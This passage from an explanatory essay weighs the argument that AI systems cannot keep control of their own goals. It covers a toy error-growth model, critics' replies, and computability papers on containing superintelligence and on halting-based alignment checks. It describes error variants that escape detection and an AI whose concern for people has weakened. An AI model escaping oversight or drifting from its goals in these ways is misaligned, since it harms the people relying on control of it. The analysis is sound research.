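Ellen argues that machines and people need different conditions, since making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400 °C while our bodies need to stay near room temperature. Taken alone, this is weak evidence of a conflict, because a furnace at 1,400 °C can operate safely near a school when its walls keep the heat in. Ellen agrees that temperature is a misleading example, since machines can measure and control it, and is more concerned about countless subtler conditions that no control system would track. That may be right, but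 it makes the argument hard to test, because nobody can say in advance which conditions to look at.

### The fifth step

Supporters and critics agree that the argument depends mainly on its fifth step, that preserving the AI's goals takes more control than any system can have. Someone can accept that every system makes mistakes, and that selection acts on some of them, and still expect the AI to correct the mistakes faster than they spread. If it does, the growth-seeking parts never take over and the conclusion doesn't follow. Petillo accepts this, and describes the gap between the control needed and the control possible as a difference in kind, which better engineering could not close.

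A simple model helps to show what the disagreement is about. Suppose an existing error grows by a factor g in each cycle, the AI then removes a fraction c of it, and new errors of size n appear. The error changes from e to

g · (1 − c) · e + n.

If g is 1.5 and the AI removes half the error each cycle, g(1 − c) is 0.75 and the error levels off at 4n. If the AI removes a fifth, g(1 − c) is 1.2 and an error grows about 9,000-fold in 50 cycles. In this model, the fifth step amounts to the claim that for some dangerous kind of error, g(1 − c) stays above 1 whatever the AI does.

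Ellen believes this mainly because selection acts through every physical interaction between a machine and its surroundings, while a control system acts only on what it detects and models. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen adds that correction itself favours variants that escape detection, because it removes the ones it detects. For the variants that escape, c is zero.

This effect is real, and computer viruses that evade scanners spread for the same reason. But it doesn't establish the fifth step. A control system only needs to track interactions that could push the conditions people need out of range. A variant that one inspection misses may also become easier to notice as it spreads. The dangerous cases are those where the damage becomes irreversible before anyone can detect it, and the argument would have to show that such cases are unavoidable.

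Petillo writes that proving the fifth step is "beyond the scope of this post", and the summary doesn't include a proof. When a reader asked for a link to one, Ellen replied that the reasoning used unfamiliar analytical language, and that there was no point in moving on to the formal version until people understood the premises. It is reasonable to want readers to understand the argument first, but others have little reason to treat the step as proven until they can check the proof.

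Work on a formal version was still under way in 2025. One aim of a June workshop at the University of Louisville was to formalise the subject, and the reading list in its announcement, *Limits to Control Workshop*, described papers on control limits and on a logical framework as forthcoming. *Limits to Control*, a description of the field last edited that July, listed impossibility theorems among the results that researchers still hoped to discover and verify.

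### Low failure rates and long periods

In the discussion of Petillo's summary, one critic accepted that small errors are nearly inevitable but denied that they have to compound. People already run very complicated systems with low failure rates. An AI could also attempt less than it could manage and use the spare resources for backups, and greater intelligence should make this easier.

Landry answered with the example of the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024. Boeing and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented this, and two fatal crashes of the same family of aircraft had already given them reason to be careful. Landry took this to show that control fails wherever nobody thought to look. But the case also supports the critic, because nobody died, regulators grounded similar aircraft for inspection, and the fault did not spread.

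Petillo gave two reasons to expect an AI to do worse than aircraft engineers. The AI in the argument shapes events across the whole world, so it has far more to control. It also doesn't depend on living things. People had a strong reason to save the ozone layer because they would have suffered without it, but a machine that doesn't need it lacks that reason. This matters if the AI's concern for people has already weakened; otherwise, the AI still has a reason to protect them.

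In the discussion of Ellen's post, another critic proposed that many copies of an AI could repeatedly check one another's software and shut down any copy that had changed. Ellen replied that such checks work for simple errors, such as a flipped bit in memory, but not for a neural network's false beliefs or for interactions across an automated economy. The objection is fair, since copies that learn the same false belief will all approve it, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of check.

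The same critic argued that engineers work much faster than natural selection, and Ellen replied that selection is more thorough. People designed the camera far faster than evolution produced the eye, but a camera doesn't clean or heal itself. Even so, people can clean a camera and replace its broken parts, so a design can keep working without every feature of an eye.

Another objection is that the argument may hold only over infinite time, in which anything possible eventually happens. Petillo denied that the argument relies on infinite time. The objection is also wrong to assume that anything possible eventually happens, because a possible disaster may never happen if the risk falls quickly enough. If the chance of disaster starts at 1 in 1,000 a year and halves every decade, the chance that it never happens is about 98%. If the risk stays at 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of avoiding disaster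 for just 1,000 years is only 37%. The question is therefore whether an AI's control improves faster than its tasks become more difficult.

An AI that cared about people and found the argument convincing might shut itself down. Petillo thought this might work for an AI still inside a laboratory. If the AI had already spread around the world, shutting down could make matters worse, because the parts hardest to switch off would be left running.

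Critics have also objected that this shows at most that control is very difficult in practice, and that proving it logically impossible would require a contradiction. People sometimes resist strong incentives for generations, and an AI might use so many independent safeguards that it would never be likely to lose control. Ellen replied that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That is a sensible point about policy, but in making it Ellen gives up the claim that every permitted set must fail.

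### Programs that no algorithm can check

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses computability theory, the study of what algorithms can do, to prove that no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether running the program on that input will harm people.

The proof takes any program T and an input for it, and constructs a second program that first runs T on that input, sealed off from the world, and then carries out an instruction that is certain to harm people. The second program does harm only if T finishes, so an algorithm that could always recognise harmful programs could also determine whether T finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program, which is also why no algorithm can settle every question about computer permissions.

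Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They accept that approximate checks are possible, but conclude that even the best would leave some chance of error, however small.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a University of Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, disputes the assumption. As with computer permissions, engineers don't need a universal checker to check the particular programs they intend to use, and they can build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected such restrictions because they thought problems like epidemics and climate change require unrestricted programs. CSER replies that even these are particular problems, and that a machine doesn't need to run every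 possible program to solve them.

An example in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* now supports CSER's reply. Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned about 40 programs, each with only five internal states, that nobody had been able to prove would run for ever. In 2024, an online collaboration determined with a computer-checked proof which five-state programs run for ever, although no single method can do this for programs of every size.

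Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI only from parts with proven properties and making sure that it always halts. A neural network that performs a fixed number of calculations always halts, so in principle one could test it on every possible input, but even a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs. A more practical method is to have a "judge" function check each output as it appears and to replace any output it rejects with one it accepts.

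This guarantee can fail when a model runs in a loop, as it does in most AI agents, because each call to the model may finish while the agent runs forever. Melo and colleagues therefore add a counter that forces the agent to stop, or a penalty that grows over time until it exceeds any possible reward. They stress that stopping makes it possible to decide whether an AI is aligned but doesn't make it aligned. They also assume that someone has already written the judge function, which for a kitchen robot would have to determine which movements are safe.

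*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) also uses Turing's result and Kurt Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof to argue that sufficiently powerful AI systems will behave in ways that nobody can predict. But unpredictable behaviour need not be harmful. Undecidability also doesn't support the fifth step of Landry's argument, because a program that no algorithm can classify might never hurt anyone.

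None of these results covers physical effects such as water, heat or smoke. Alfonseca and colleagues treat harm as a ready-made instruction in their proof, so the proof doesn't show which physical actions cause harm or whether small effects build up. The guarantee from Melo and colleagues covers only a program's outputs. A robot's outputs are commands to its motors, and their effects can continue after the program stops. For example, if the kitchen robot opens a gas tap, the gas keeps flowing after its program halts on schedule.
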